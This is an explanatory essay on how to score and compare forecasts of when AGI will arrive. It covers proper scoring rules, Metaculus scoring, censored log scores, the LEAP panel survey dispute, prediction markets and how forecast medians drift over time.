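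The score also equals the average distance between the forecast's possible dates and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two dates drawn independently from the forecast. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to 2030 and a 50% chance to 2040, and AGI arrives in 2030. The average distance from the outcome is five years, and so is the average distance between two random draws, so the score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Someone who had put a 100% chance on 2035 would score 5.

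If AGI arrives, the score is infinite for any forecaster who gave "never" some probability. In the fuller statement that B might have published, B gave a 4% chance that AGI would never exist, so B's F(t) never rises above 96%. Once AGI has arrived, the right answer for every later year is yes, and each of those years adds at least 0.04² = 0.0016 to B's score. There is no last year, so the total is infinite. It is also infinite for someone who gave "never" 60%, so the score doesn't distinguish a small doubt from a large one. Gneiting and Raftery prove that CRPS is strictly proper only for forecasts with a finite mean, which excludes any forecast that includes "never".

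The solution is to stop adding at a fixed horizon, such as 2100. "After 2100" and "never" then count as the same outcome. Over fifty years, B's small doubt adds a penalty of only 0.08. The score is still proper because it is a sum of Brier scores.

The horizon has to be fixed before anyone knows the outcome, because it can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose a third forecaster, C, gives a 70% chance to 2033 and a 30% chance to never, and AGI arrives in 2033. C's penalty is zero for each year before 2033 and 0.09 for each year from 2033 on. With a horizon of 2050, C scores 1.62, which is better than B's 2.29. With a horizon of 2100, C scores 6.12, which is worse than B's 2.32.

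Gneiting and Raftery also allow questions to have different weights. A government that mainly needs to know about the 2030s could give questions about those years double weight, as long as it announced the weights in advance.

### How Metaculus scores date questions

Metaculus bases its scores on the log score and reverses the sign, so higher is better. Metaculus says it prefers log scores to Brier scores because they are more sensitive to events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, which the site exists partly to forecast.

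For a date question, the site rescales the question's range to a length of 1 and uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the correct date. It adds 0.01 to the height everywhere, so nobody can get an infinitely bad score. It also caps the curve's height at about 35, so nobody can put all their probability on a single day.

The baseline score compares this height with a flat forecast over the range. Metaculus gave the formula in the 2024 edition of its FAQ, and the limits in the current edition, +183 and −230, still fit it:

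100 × (ln(height) − ln(baseline)) / 2

The baseline is 1 if the range is closed at both ends. Many questions have an open upper bound, which means the event can happen after the last date on the scale. The baseline is then 0.95, because the flat forecast assigns 5% to later dates. If A and B entered their forecasts on an evenly spaced scale from 2027 to 2060 with an open upper bound, A would score about +78 and B about +53 for an arrival in 2032. For 2040, A would score about −92 and B about −8.

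These numbers depend heavily on the range. If the scale ran to 2199, the flat forecast would be much easier to beat, and both A and B would gain about 80 points whatever year AGI arrived. On a question with a very long range, a forecaster may therefore get a high baseline score just by knowing that AGI was unlikely to arrive as late as the 2150s.

The peer score avoids this problem by comparing forecasters with one another. It is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100, so the scores on any question add up to zero. Metaculus appears to halve these scores too for date questions, since its published limits for them are ±408. If only A and B took part, A would get about +25 and B −25 if AGI arrived in 2032. If it arrived in 2040, A would get −84 and B +84.

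If the event hasn't happened by the end of an open range, Metaculus scores only the total probability the forecast placed beyond the upper bound, as it would for a yes-or-no question. Probability placed on a later year, such as 2250, therefore counts the same as probability placed on "never". The upper bound serves as the horizon that CRPS requires, though on Metaculus the question writer chooses it.

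The final score is an average over the life of the question, with each forecast weighted by how long it stood. If the question resolves early, Metaculus scores the remaining time as zero. This shrinks the scores of people who were right, but without it forecasters could cheat. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of failing a review this week and being fired immediately, and otherwise a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast for "fired this year" is 24% this week, then 5% if Alex passes the review.

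Without the zeros, Alex could expect 36 points from forecasting honestly and 68 from saying 99% this week and 5% afterwards, because only a "yes" can end the question early. With the zeros, Alex could expect 56 points from forecasting honestly and 48 from the trick. Any question of the form "AGI by 2040?" has the same weakness, because it too can resolve early only as "yes".

### When the rules disagree

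The interval score, CRPS and log score all rank A ahead of B if AGI arrives in 2032, and B ahead of A if it arrives in 2040. They give different rankings if it arrives in 2037, the first year after A's interval ends.

| Penalty if AGI arrives in 2037 | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score | 16 | 22 | A |
| CRPS | 2.33 | 2.60 | A |
| Log score | 5.48 | 3.75 | B |

The interval score and CRPS both measure distance, so it matters that A missed by only a year. The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the year AGI arrived. A gave 2037 just 0.4%, and the much higher probability it gave 2036 doesn't improve its log score. The score would be the same if AGI had arrived in 2040, which A also gave 0.4%. *Scoring Rules* compares two forecasts of the number of goals in a football match that give the actual result the same probability. They tie on the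 log score, but the one that also gave a large probability to results far from the actual one does worse on CRPS.

Both approaches are defensible. A planner who prepared for 2036 would be nearly ready in 2037, so it seems reasonable to give A some credit for being close. But when a forecaster says an event is very unlikely in a particular year, the log score tests that claim directly. Metaculus surveyed its users about the choice, found them fairly evenly split, and kept its existing local score.

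Differences like this don't always disappear with more data. Gneiting and Raftery scored 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each a bell curve centred on the average of five runs of a weather model. They varied the width of the curves to find which width scored best under each rule. CRPS was best when the curves were 1.62 times as wide as the spread of the model runs, and the log score when they were 2.41 times as wide. Both rules are proper, but the log score was best with wider curves because it heavily penalises a narrow curve when the outcome falls far out in its tail. An improper rule, which rewarded the height of the curve at the outcome, was best at 0.05 times the spread, a width that treats the forecast as almost certain.

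If one forecaster's probabilities were exactly right, every proper rule would rank that person first on average. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* notes, citing work by Patton, that the ranking of two imperfect forecasters can depend on the rule, even with unlimited data. Nobody's AGI forecast is exactly right, so choosing a rule also means choosing which mistakes to penalize most.

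Metaculus staff compared two ways of combining users' forecasts on AI questions with numerical or date answers. One was a simple median, and the other gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result towards the extremes. The median did slightly better on CRPS, with 0.096 against 0.103, and its advantage was larger on the log score. One of the staff attributed the larger gap mainly to the fact that the log score penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

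The choice of scoring rule also depends on what the forecaster has published. A's interval score requires only the two dates in the forecast, but the other scores require the whole curve, including the last 10%, which A never described. Spreading that 10% over the four years to 2040 instead of the 24 years to 2060 would lower A's log score for 2037 from 5.48 to 3.69, and A would narrowly beat B. A's CRPS would fall only from 2.33 to 2.27. A forecaster who wants to be judged by the log score should therefore publish a probability for every year, especially the unlikely ones.

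## Scoring a forecast before AGI arrives

Nobody can yet calculate an interval score or a full CRPS for an AGI forecast, because both require an arrival date. Until AGI arrives, evaluators can score the part of the forecast that covers dates already past, or use people's judgement in place of the outcome.

### Scoring "not yet"

Medical researchers have long had the same difficulty. If a study ends after five years and a patient is still alive, they know only that she survived for more than five years. Statisticians call this right censoring, and they analyze such data with survival analysis. Until AGI arrives, its arrival date is censored in the same way, because we know only that it is later than today.

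Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, set out a general method. The scorer fixes a cut-off date, merges all the probability that the forecast puts after that date into one answer, "later or never", and then applies an ordinary proper score. The log score becomes

- −ln f(T) if AGI arrived on date T, before the cut-off
- −ln(1 − F(cut-off)) if it didn't

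where f(T) is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the arrival date, or the probability of the arrival year if the forecast is by year. The Brier version adds up the squared errors for the years up to the cut-off and ignores later ones.

Take two forecasters, X and Y, who gave their probabilities at the start of 2024, and suppose 2026 ends without AGI.

| AGI by the end of | X's probability | X's Brier score | Y's probability | Y's Brier score |
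|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10% | 0.0100 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| 2025 | 25% | 0.0625 | 4% | 0.0016 |
| 2026 | 45% | 0.2025 | 7% | 0.0049 |
| Total | – | 0.275 | – | 0.007 |

X's total is about 40 times Y's, which makes X look hopeless. The log penalties, 0.60 for X and 0.07 for Y, are easier to interpret. X gave a 55% chance to what happened and Y gave it 93%. The ratio of these, 0.93/0.55, is about 1.7, and it measures how strongly the evidence favours Y. (Statisticians call it the likelihood ratio.)

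The Brier total looks much worse for X because it counts one fact three times. If AGI doesn't exist at the end of 2026, it can't have existed at the end of 2024 or 2025 either. The log score counts only the new information from each year. X's forecast implies a 10% chance of AGI in 2024, a 17% chance in 2025 if it hadn't arrived by then, and a 27% chance in 2026 if it still hadn't. The chance of no AGI in all three years is therefore 0.90 × 0.83 × 0.73 = 0.55. The Brier total is still a proper score, but it doesn't measure the weight of the evidence.

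A ratio of 1.7 is only weak evidence for Y's forecast over X's. A reader who began by thinking X's forecast twice as likely to be right as Y's should still slightly prefer X's. X had given a 55% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026, so no rival could have done much better than Y. Even someone who was certain that AGI would never arrive would have beaten X by a ratio of only 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

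The evidence gets stronger if AGI keeps failing to arrive. Here is how it might build up, with invented probabilities for the later years.

| No AGI by the end of | X had said | Y had said | Ratio in favour of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 45% | 7% | 1.7 |
| 2028 | 70% | 12% | 2.9 |
| 2030 | 85% | 20% | 5.3 |
| 2032 | 95% | 30% | 14 |

If AGI had not arrived by 2032, X could say little to defend the forecast. But AGI's arrival can outweigh years of evidence from its absence. If X had given a 13% chance of arrival in 2027 and Y had given 2%, AGI arriving that year would shift the evidence from 1.7 to one in favour of Y to 6.5 to one in favour of X.

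### Why late forecasters lead the table

Until AGI arrives, the best censored score belongs to the forecaster with the lowest F(now), the probability they gave to AGI arriving by now. Someone who says "never" has a perfect score every year until AGI arrives, when the log penalty becomes infinite. This seems to contradict the claim that the rule is proper, since forecasters who wanted to top the table in 2026 should have said 0%.

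The contradiction goes away once we count all the possible outcomes. Suppose X's probabilities were right. Then there was a 45% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026 and X would score much better than Y, and a 55% chance that it wouldn't and Y would be ahead. X's expected log penalty was 1.17, and Y's was 1.72. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but a table published before AGI arrives shows only the outcomes that favor those who predicted a late arrival.

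A medical study of 1,000 patients includes some who die early, so a model that predicts long survival for everyone soon scores badly. AGI forecasters have only one event to predict, so no early cases can reveal the same error. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes the traditional measure in survival analysis as a test of how well a model ranks people. That measure would be no use for AGI forecasts, because there is only one event and so nothing to rank.

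A careless scorer can make the problem worse by applying the scoring rule incorrectly. One mistake is to add up Brier scores only for the years before AGI arrives. The correct answer in each of those years is "no", so a forecaster who always says 0% gets a perfect score whatever happens. The scorer has to continue to the cut-off, counting "yes" as the correct answer once AGI has arrived. The opposite mistake is to continue past the cut-off only if AGI has arrived. "Yes" is then the only answer that can be correct for the years after the cut-off, so forecasters get the best score by claiming to be certain of it. Specialists have made similar mistakes. A version of CRPS for censored data was published in 2020, but Rindt and colleagues showed in 2022 that it is not proper in general, according to Jonkers and colleagues. The 2022 paper also established that the censored log score is proper.

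The cut-off, like the horizon for CRPS, has to be fixed in advance. Publishing a table of early forecasters' penalties every January, with a plan to stop if AGI arrives, guarantees that late forecasters never do worse than early ones.

Survival researchers also have to account for patients who drop out of studies at unpredictable times, which they usually do by giving extra weight to the patients they managed to follow. AGI forecasters mostly don't have this problem. Observation stops on the same known day for all of them, so the simple formulas are enough.

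If a scorer uses a forecaster's own forecast to fill in the missing arrival date, the forecast influences its own score. Jonkers and colleagues tested scores that take their weights from the forecast being judged, using simulated data where they knew the true probabilities. They found that these scores could rank a wrong forecast above the true one. Yanagisawa's *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) proves that related scores are proper under certain conditions. As Jonkers and colleagues describe it, the weights have to come from the correct distribution of event times, which for AGI is what the forecasts are trying to estimate.

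A censored score doesn't measure the forecast beyond the cut-off. If a third forecaster gave the same probabilities as X up to 2026, but put the remaining 55% on "never" instead of on the next few years, the two would get the same score despite disagreeing about what happens next.

### Early dates in a survey from 2012

The forecasts in Müller and Bostrom's survey are old enough to score this way. They wrote to 549 people in four groups. The first group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and often took a critical view of claims of easy progress. The second had attended conferences on AGI. The third belonged to a Greek association of AI researchers, and only about one in ten of them replied. The fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

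Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole gave 2022 as the median year by which there was a 10% chance of a machine that could do most human professions, and this 10% year has now passed for every group. The table shows the probability of such a machine by the end of 2026 implied by each group's median answers, if probability rises in a straight line from the 10% year to the 50% year. The last column is the censored log penalty if no such machine exists by then.

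| Group | Replies | 10% year | 50% year | Chance by end of 2026 | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 15% | 0.16 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 19% | 0.21 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 18% | 0.20 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 13% | 0.14 |

The forecasters gave each of the four missed dates a 10% chance, so they expected a miss nine times out of ten. Each miss adds a log penalty of 0.105. The misses also aren't independent, because a machine that didn't exist in 2024 didn't exist in 2020 either, and some respondents belonged to more than one group.

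After more than 13 years, the evidence favours the most-cited authors over the people from the AGI conferences by a ratio of 1.07 to 1, so we can learn almost nothing from the survey's early dates about which group understood AI better. Those dates don't discredit the survey as a whole either. If the machine still doesn't exist at the end of 2040, a sceptic who always said "never" will have beaten the overall median forecast by two to one. The ratio wouldn't reach ten to one until 2075, when nearly all of the respondents will be dead.

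Two people ticked "never" even for the 10% year. They must be near the top of any table ranking individuals today, but their lead, like Y's, is little evidence about their judgement.

All these scores assume that "not yet" is the right answer. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained whether "most human professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Many people work with their hands, so on either reading it seems fair to say that the machine hasn't arrived. But if a generous judge decided that it had arrived during 2026, the AGI conference group would move from last to first, because it gave a 2.2% chance of arrival in that year and the others gave between 1.3% and 1.6%.

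Forecasts that give only a date take even longer to test. Müller and Bostrom also published the results of a vote at a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, six said within ten years, and by 2016 they had been proved wrong. A hundred said more than 50 years or never, so they can't be proved right before the end of 2056.

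### Predicting what other people will say

Waiting until the 2050s isn't much help for deciding which forecasters to trust now. Some researchers have therefore looked for scores that don't need an outcome and instead compare a forecaster's answers with other people's. They call these intersubjective scores.

The Forecasting Research Institute considered several ways to score its expert panel's forecasts before the outcomes are known. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the panel, mentions reciprocal scoring, which comes from a 2021 paper by Karger and colleagues. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict another group's forecast, so the organiser can score them and pay prizes as soon as the other group has answered. For example, an organiser might split forecasters into two groups and ask each person in the first to predict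 the second group's median probability of AGI by 2035. If that median is 30%, someone who predicted 35% has a squared error of 0.0025 and someone who predicted 60% has a squared error of 0.09.

The argument for this method is that the truth is the easiest thing for two separate groups to agree on. If I think the people in the other group are careful, have seen the same evidence as I have and want the right answer, my own best estimate is also my best guess at theirs, and they will reason the same way about me. There is some evidence that this works. Murphy and colleagues cite Karger and colleagues as finding that similar pooled expert estimates turned out to be accurate. That is encouraging for questions where experts know a lot and somebody can later check the answer, but it is less clear that it carries over to AGI, where nobody has ever checked an estimate against the outcome.

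Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters on how closely they predict another group's forecast. Those predictions are useful as forecasts of AGI only if the other group is skilled and its members believe the first group is skilled too. The groups must also not share the same mistake, because the method rewards forecasters for repeating it. If both groups have read the same overconfident essay and put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 80%, forecasters who answer 80% score well, and anyone who recognizes the essay's flaws and gives their own estimate scores badly.

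The method also works only if forecasters have no easier number to agree on than the truth. Metaculus, for example, publishes a forecast of when general AI, by its own definition, will arrive. If everyone in both groups copies that forecast, they will all get perfect scores without having thought about AI.

Private knowledge creates another problem. Someone at an AI company may know about an unreleased model that makes AGI by 2035 much more likely. A proper score based on the outcome would reward her for using this knowledge. Reciprocal scoring penalises her for it, because the other group has never heard of the model. (Some members of the Institute's panel skip questions because they have inside information.)

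Another method on the panel's list, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, partly deals with this. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they score higher if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If 40% of a group expects AGI by 2035 but the group predicted that only 25% would, the people who gave that answer score higher, so someone with an unusual opinion has less reason to hide it. But the method is designed to encourage honest answers, which can still be wrong.

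When Murphy and colleagues wrote their paper, the Institute was still running experiments to find out which method best encouraged accuracy while making sense to the forecasters.

A more modest use for these scores is to find people likely to be good forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) reviewed ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve, and listed intersubjective measures as one of five kinds of clue. On that view, a good reciprocal score is a reason to listen to someone's AGI forecast, but it doesn't test the forecast itself.

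### A panel as the judge

The expert panel's AGI question also depends on opinion, because a majority vote of the panel decides it. But panellists will vote after they have had the chance to see what the systems can do, so their opinions should reflect real events that two groups guessing about each other in 2026 can't yet see. Scoring still has to wait for the vote, though.

The vote will be accurate only if panellists apply the written definition and know enough about the systems to do so. Even then, the panel could recognise AGI late. Two panellists might both expect a company to start selling a qualifying system in 2040. One thinks the rest of the panel will recognise it within months. The other expects that to take eight years, because people have argued about the word "AGI" for so long. The first should answer 2040 and the second 2048, even though they agree about when the system will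 arrive.

The panel's makeup could also decide the result. For a separate vote planned for December 2030, the Institute told its forecasters that the panel was 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy experts, and that it would recruit a panel with this mix if the existing one had changed too much. If a borderline system persuaded 65% of the computer scientists and industry people but only 35% of the economists and policy experts, 51.5% of this panel would say yes and AGI would count as existing. If the four professions had equal weight, as they do in the Institute's published averages, the result would be exactly 50% and AGI would not count as existing.

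Panellists who have made forecasts would also be voting on whether their own forecasts were right. One vote among hundreds rarely changes a result, and the Institute plans to reward truthful answers in the 2030 vote, but panellists may still favour their own forecasts because they want to have been right, even with no prize at stake.

### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

The vote planned for 2030 has already caused some confusion. In their first survey, in the summer of 2025, Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and an effective collaborator in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario, it can write a prize-winning novel, compress years of research into months or less, and outperform every freelance software engineer. They then asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030,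 choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress up to that point.

The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. But in a paper released in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" of the world most closely mirroring that scenario. They had turned an expected share of votes into a probability. These can be very different, because a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win.

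Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected first. Bouchard pointed out that the paper had dropped the words "best matching", which the Institute quickly agreed to restore, and then that the question hadn't asked for a probability. After trying several times to explain the second point, Bouchard passed the argument to titotal, a pseudonymous writer with a stronger reputation for mathematics, who explained it in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (LEAP is the panel's acronym).

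titotal separates three questions that the paper had run together:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The paper's main text reported an answer to the first, a footnote described the second, and the survey had asked the third.

Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. If progress is rapid, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, she still expects 20% to choose "rapid", because some people are easily impressed. The share she should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, well above the 23% chance she gives to rapid progress itself. Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Murphy and colleagues score single-number answers by squared error, which makes 36% her best answer. Under absolute error it would be 20%, because she thinks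 there is a 77% chance that the share will be 20%.

Nobody can recover the experts' real opinion from the published figure alone, because it also depends on how they expected the panel to split. If the average expert had the same view of the panel as she does, an expected share of 23% would imply only a 4% chance of rapid progress. If experts thought 60% of the panel would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 10% would choose it otherwise, the implied chance would be 26%.

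These calculations also assume that respondents answered the question as written. titotal doubts it, because the question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he had misread it. If even the paper confuses the three questions, some people who answered in the middle of a long survey probably did too. titotal concludes that the result will always need a caveat.

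The Institute corrected all three references to the result, which was a good change but couldn't fix the answers themselves. The revised text says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario is the closest match.

Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper and was lead author of the 2021 paper on reciprocal scoring, defended the design. He said the Institute wanted a question it could score, and people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true. He also argued that asking about the panel usefully separates a stubborn person's views from everyone else's, because someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still sensibly predict what their colleagues will say. He didn't think the error greatly affected the paper's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that last point.

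The argument about Bob is weaker than it looks. Two people might both expect a 50% chance that the panel chooses "rapid", one because he trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, and the other because he thinks the panel will vote more or less at random. A single question about the panel doesn't distinguish between these reasons. titotal suggests asking experts directly how likely they think each scenario is, and adding questions about the panel that the Institute can score. This seems clearly better, because the direct question shows what experts believe about AI and the others show how well they predict their colleagues.

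The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question on AGI avoids half of the problem, because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree rather than the size of the vote. It still asks panellists to forecast a vote, and doesn't ask whether they themselves expect AGI. Many of them probably do, but the Institute went beyond the question when it put the result under a heading that began "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100".

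### Money tied up for years

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price gives a probability, and traders who are wrong lose money. These markets are less useful for events many years away, because their prices can be badly wrong without anyone having a good reason to correct them.

Imagine a contract that pays $1 at the end of 2046 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Its price is 50 cents, which seems to imply a 50% chance of AGI by that date. A trader who thinks the chance is only 10% would still do better to put her 50 cents in a savings account. At 4% interest, it would grow to about $1.10 over the 20 years she would have to wait for the contract to pay, so the savings account would be better even if she were certain to win the bet.

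People who bet on an early arrival give up less interest than people who bet on a late one, because they get paid as soon as AGI arrives. Someone who expects it within two years gives up very little, so the market price may be biased towards early dates. But a trader who thinks AGI would make money almost worthless, or kill everyone, has little reason to bet on it at any price, which biases the market towards later dates.

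A market could fix the first problem by paying interest on the money it holds. Traders would still have to wait decades for a verdict, and trust that the market will survive until then and that its judges will apply the criteria fairly. Many would sell early instead, but their profit would then depend on what other traders believed on the day they sold.

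## Comparing forecasts made at different times

AGI forecasters usually revise their dates long before anyone can score them. A date may change because the forecaster has learned something about AI, or only because time has passed, the question or method has changed, or different people answered.

### How a median slips without any news

Suppose a forecaster writing at the start of 2027 gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 60% by the end of 2036. If 2028 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the remaining possibilities, which together had a probability of 80%, must now add up to 100%. The forecaster therefore subtracts 20 percentage points from each later figure and divides the result by 0.8.

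| AGI by the end of | Forecast at the start of 2027 | Same forecast at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 0% |
| 2033 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 2036 | 60% | 50% |

The median has moved from 2033 to 2036, although the forecaster's beliefs about AI haven't changed. The median moves further when the forecaster had put more probability on the early years. If the forecaster had put only 2% on arrival by the end of 2028, it would have moved by about four months.

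The median forecast can stay the same number of years away as time passes. If AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year until it does, the median is 13.5 years away, because the chance of going that long without AGI is about one half (0.95^13.5 ≈ 0.5). If AGI has not arrived a year later, the median is still 13.5 years away. At 3.4% a year, it would always be 20 years away, and a forecaster could have said "20 years" in 1960, 1990 and 2020 without inconsistency.

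Few people should hold the yearly chance fixed for that long, since decades without AGI suggest that it is harder to build than they thought. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that allows for this. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

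If each year since 1956 counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, there had been 65 failures by the end of 2021. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1 in 67 chance (1.5%) of AGI in 2022 and a median arrival date of 2087, 66 years away. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, the median will be 2117, 81 years away. The median date moves two years later for every year that passes without AGI.

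Laplace's rule is too crude to use unmodified, because it implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson's model lets the user choose a lower starting chance and how quickly failures reduce it. If the starting chance is 1 in 100, a century of failure lowers the yearly chance to 1 in 200 on one setting but only to 1 in 110 on another. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He says one weakness of the model is that it leaves out evidence about how close AI already is to AGI.

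Someone who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived should expect to push their median arrival date back by a year or more every year. If a forecaster gives AGI a real chance of arriving soon but keeps their median at 2033 year after year, they must be seeing signs of faster progress than they expected.

### Is AGI always 20 years away?

People have long complained that experts always put AGI about 20 years in the future. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested this on 95 predictions made since 1950, after reducing each one to a single date. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). One popular explanation for choosing 20 years is that it is soon enough to make a researcher's work sound important, but too late for anyone to prove the prediction wrong during the researcher's career.

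They called the expert figure weak evidence for the complaint. They found even less evidence for a rival theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet column when they compared experts with others. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the type of person who had made them, and found that 54% of those from AGI researchers gave a date 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists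 and 13% for everyone else. He still saw a preference for that range in every group but the last, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". His new range was also 50% wider than the old one, which makes a high share easier to reach.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the whole set, and concluded that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that failed predictions aren't a fair sample of old ones. A prediction from 1980 that AI was 20 years away had failed by 2012, but a prediction of 50 years had not. Failed predictions should therefore be shorter than the rest. If they look the same, people must have been making shorter predictions recently than they used to, rather than repeating the same number.

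A direct comparison supports the complaint more. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, with 65 predictions left after removing duplicates and survey summaries. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted number of years until AI is only 0.13, so the predicted wait hardly changed over time. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, which left little time for change, and the six made before 1980 all had shorter timelines than the overall median of 30 years.

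The surveys AI Impacts has run since then don't fit the complaint. These are their 50% dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast distance to HLMI has shrunk from 45 years to close to 20. If it had stayed at 45 years, the 2024 survey would have given 2069. The date for the full automation of labour has also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues give 2164 for the 2022 survey, compared with 2098 in the 2024 one.

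Critics can fairly object to a repeated forecast of "20 years" when the forecaster claims to know how much work remains. Someone who said in 2006 that AGI needed 20 years of ordinary engineering, and says the same in 2026, should explain where the extra 20 years of work came from. Someone who believes AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year can repeat the forecast without such an explanation, because the median stays about 20 years away, but should say what would change the 3.4%.

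### Probabilities for one fixed date

Because median forecasts tend to move later over time, it is better to compare the probability a forecaster gives to one defined event by a fixed date, such as AGI by the end of 2035. A forecaster with coherent beliefs should expect this probability to stay the same on average, because anyone who expects to give a higher probability next year already has a reason to raise it today.

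The forecaster in the first table gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, including a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The probability for 2033 would rise to 100% if AGI arrived by the end of 2028 and fall to 37.5% if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 37.5% = 50%, so the forecaster expected no change on average.

That average includes the futures in which AGI arrives. Any record we can look at today comes from a world where it hasn't, so without other news the probabilities for fixed dates should have been falling. Eli Lifland's went up. In 2021 he gave a little over 10% to transformative AI by 2036. According to the AI Futures Project, he raised this to about 20% in July 2022 after he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. By December 2024 his median for AGI was 2032, which implies more than 50% by 2036. (The first figure is for a different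 milestone, so the comparison is rough.)

A rise like that doesn't prove that Lifland's earlier forecasts were careless. A coherent forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching 50%. Half of the forecasts that reach 50% should come true, so a higher chance of getting there would mean that the event was more than 10% likely at the start. His revision was therefore somewhat surprising, but a sensible forecaster might well have to make one that large.

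*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this reasoning into a general test. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their forecasts should, on average, become more certain.

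They illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and gives the probability that both will be heads.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, then either | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The last row covers half of all cases, so the average movement is 0.1875. This equals the uncertainty at the start, 0.25 × 0.75, all of which is gone by the end.

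If an AGI forecaster's yearly probabilities for 2035 are 50%, 70%, 45%, 75% and 50%, the movement (the sum of the squared changes) is 0.255. That is slightly more than a coherent forecaster who starts at 50% should expect over the whole life of the question, yet this forecaster ends exactly as uncertain as at the start. This looks like overreaction to the news, but one record is weak evidence. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster who starts at 50% should show movement above 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31. Even 1.31 would take 33 swings of 20 points each. A single record with very little movement can never fail the test.

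The test has more power when forecasters answer many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount, after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

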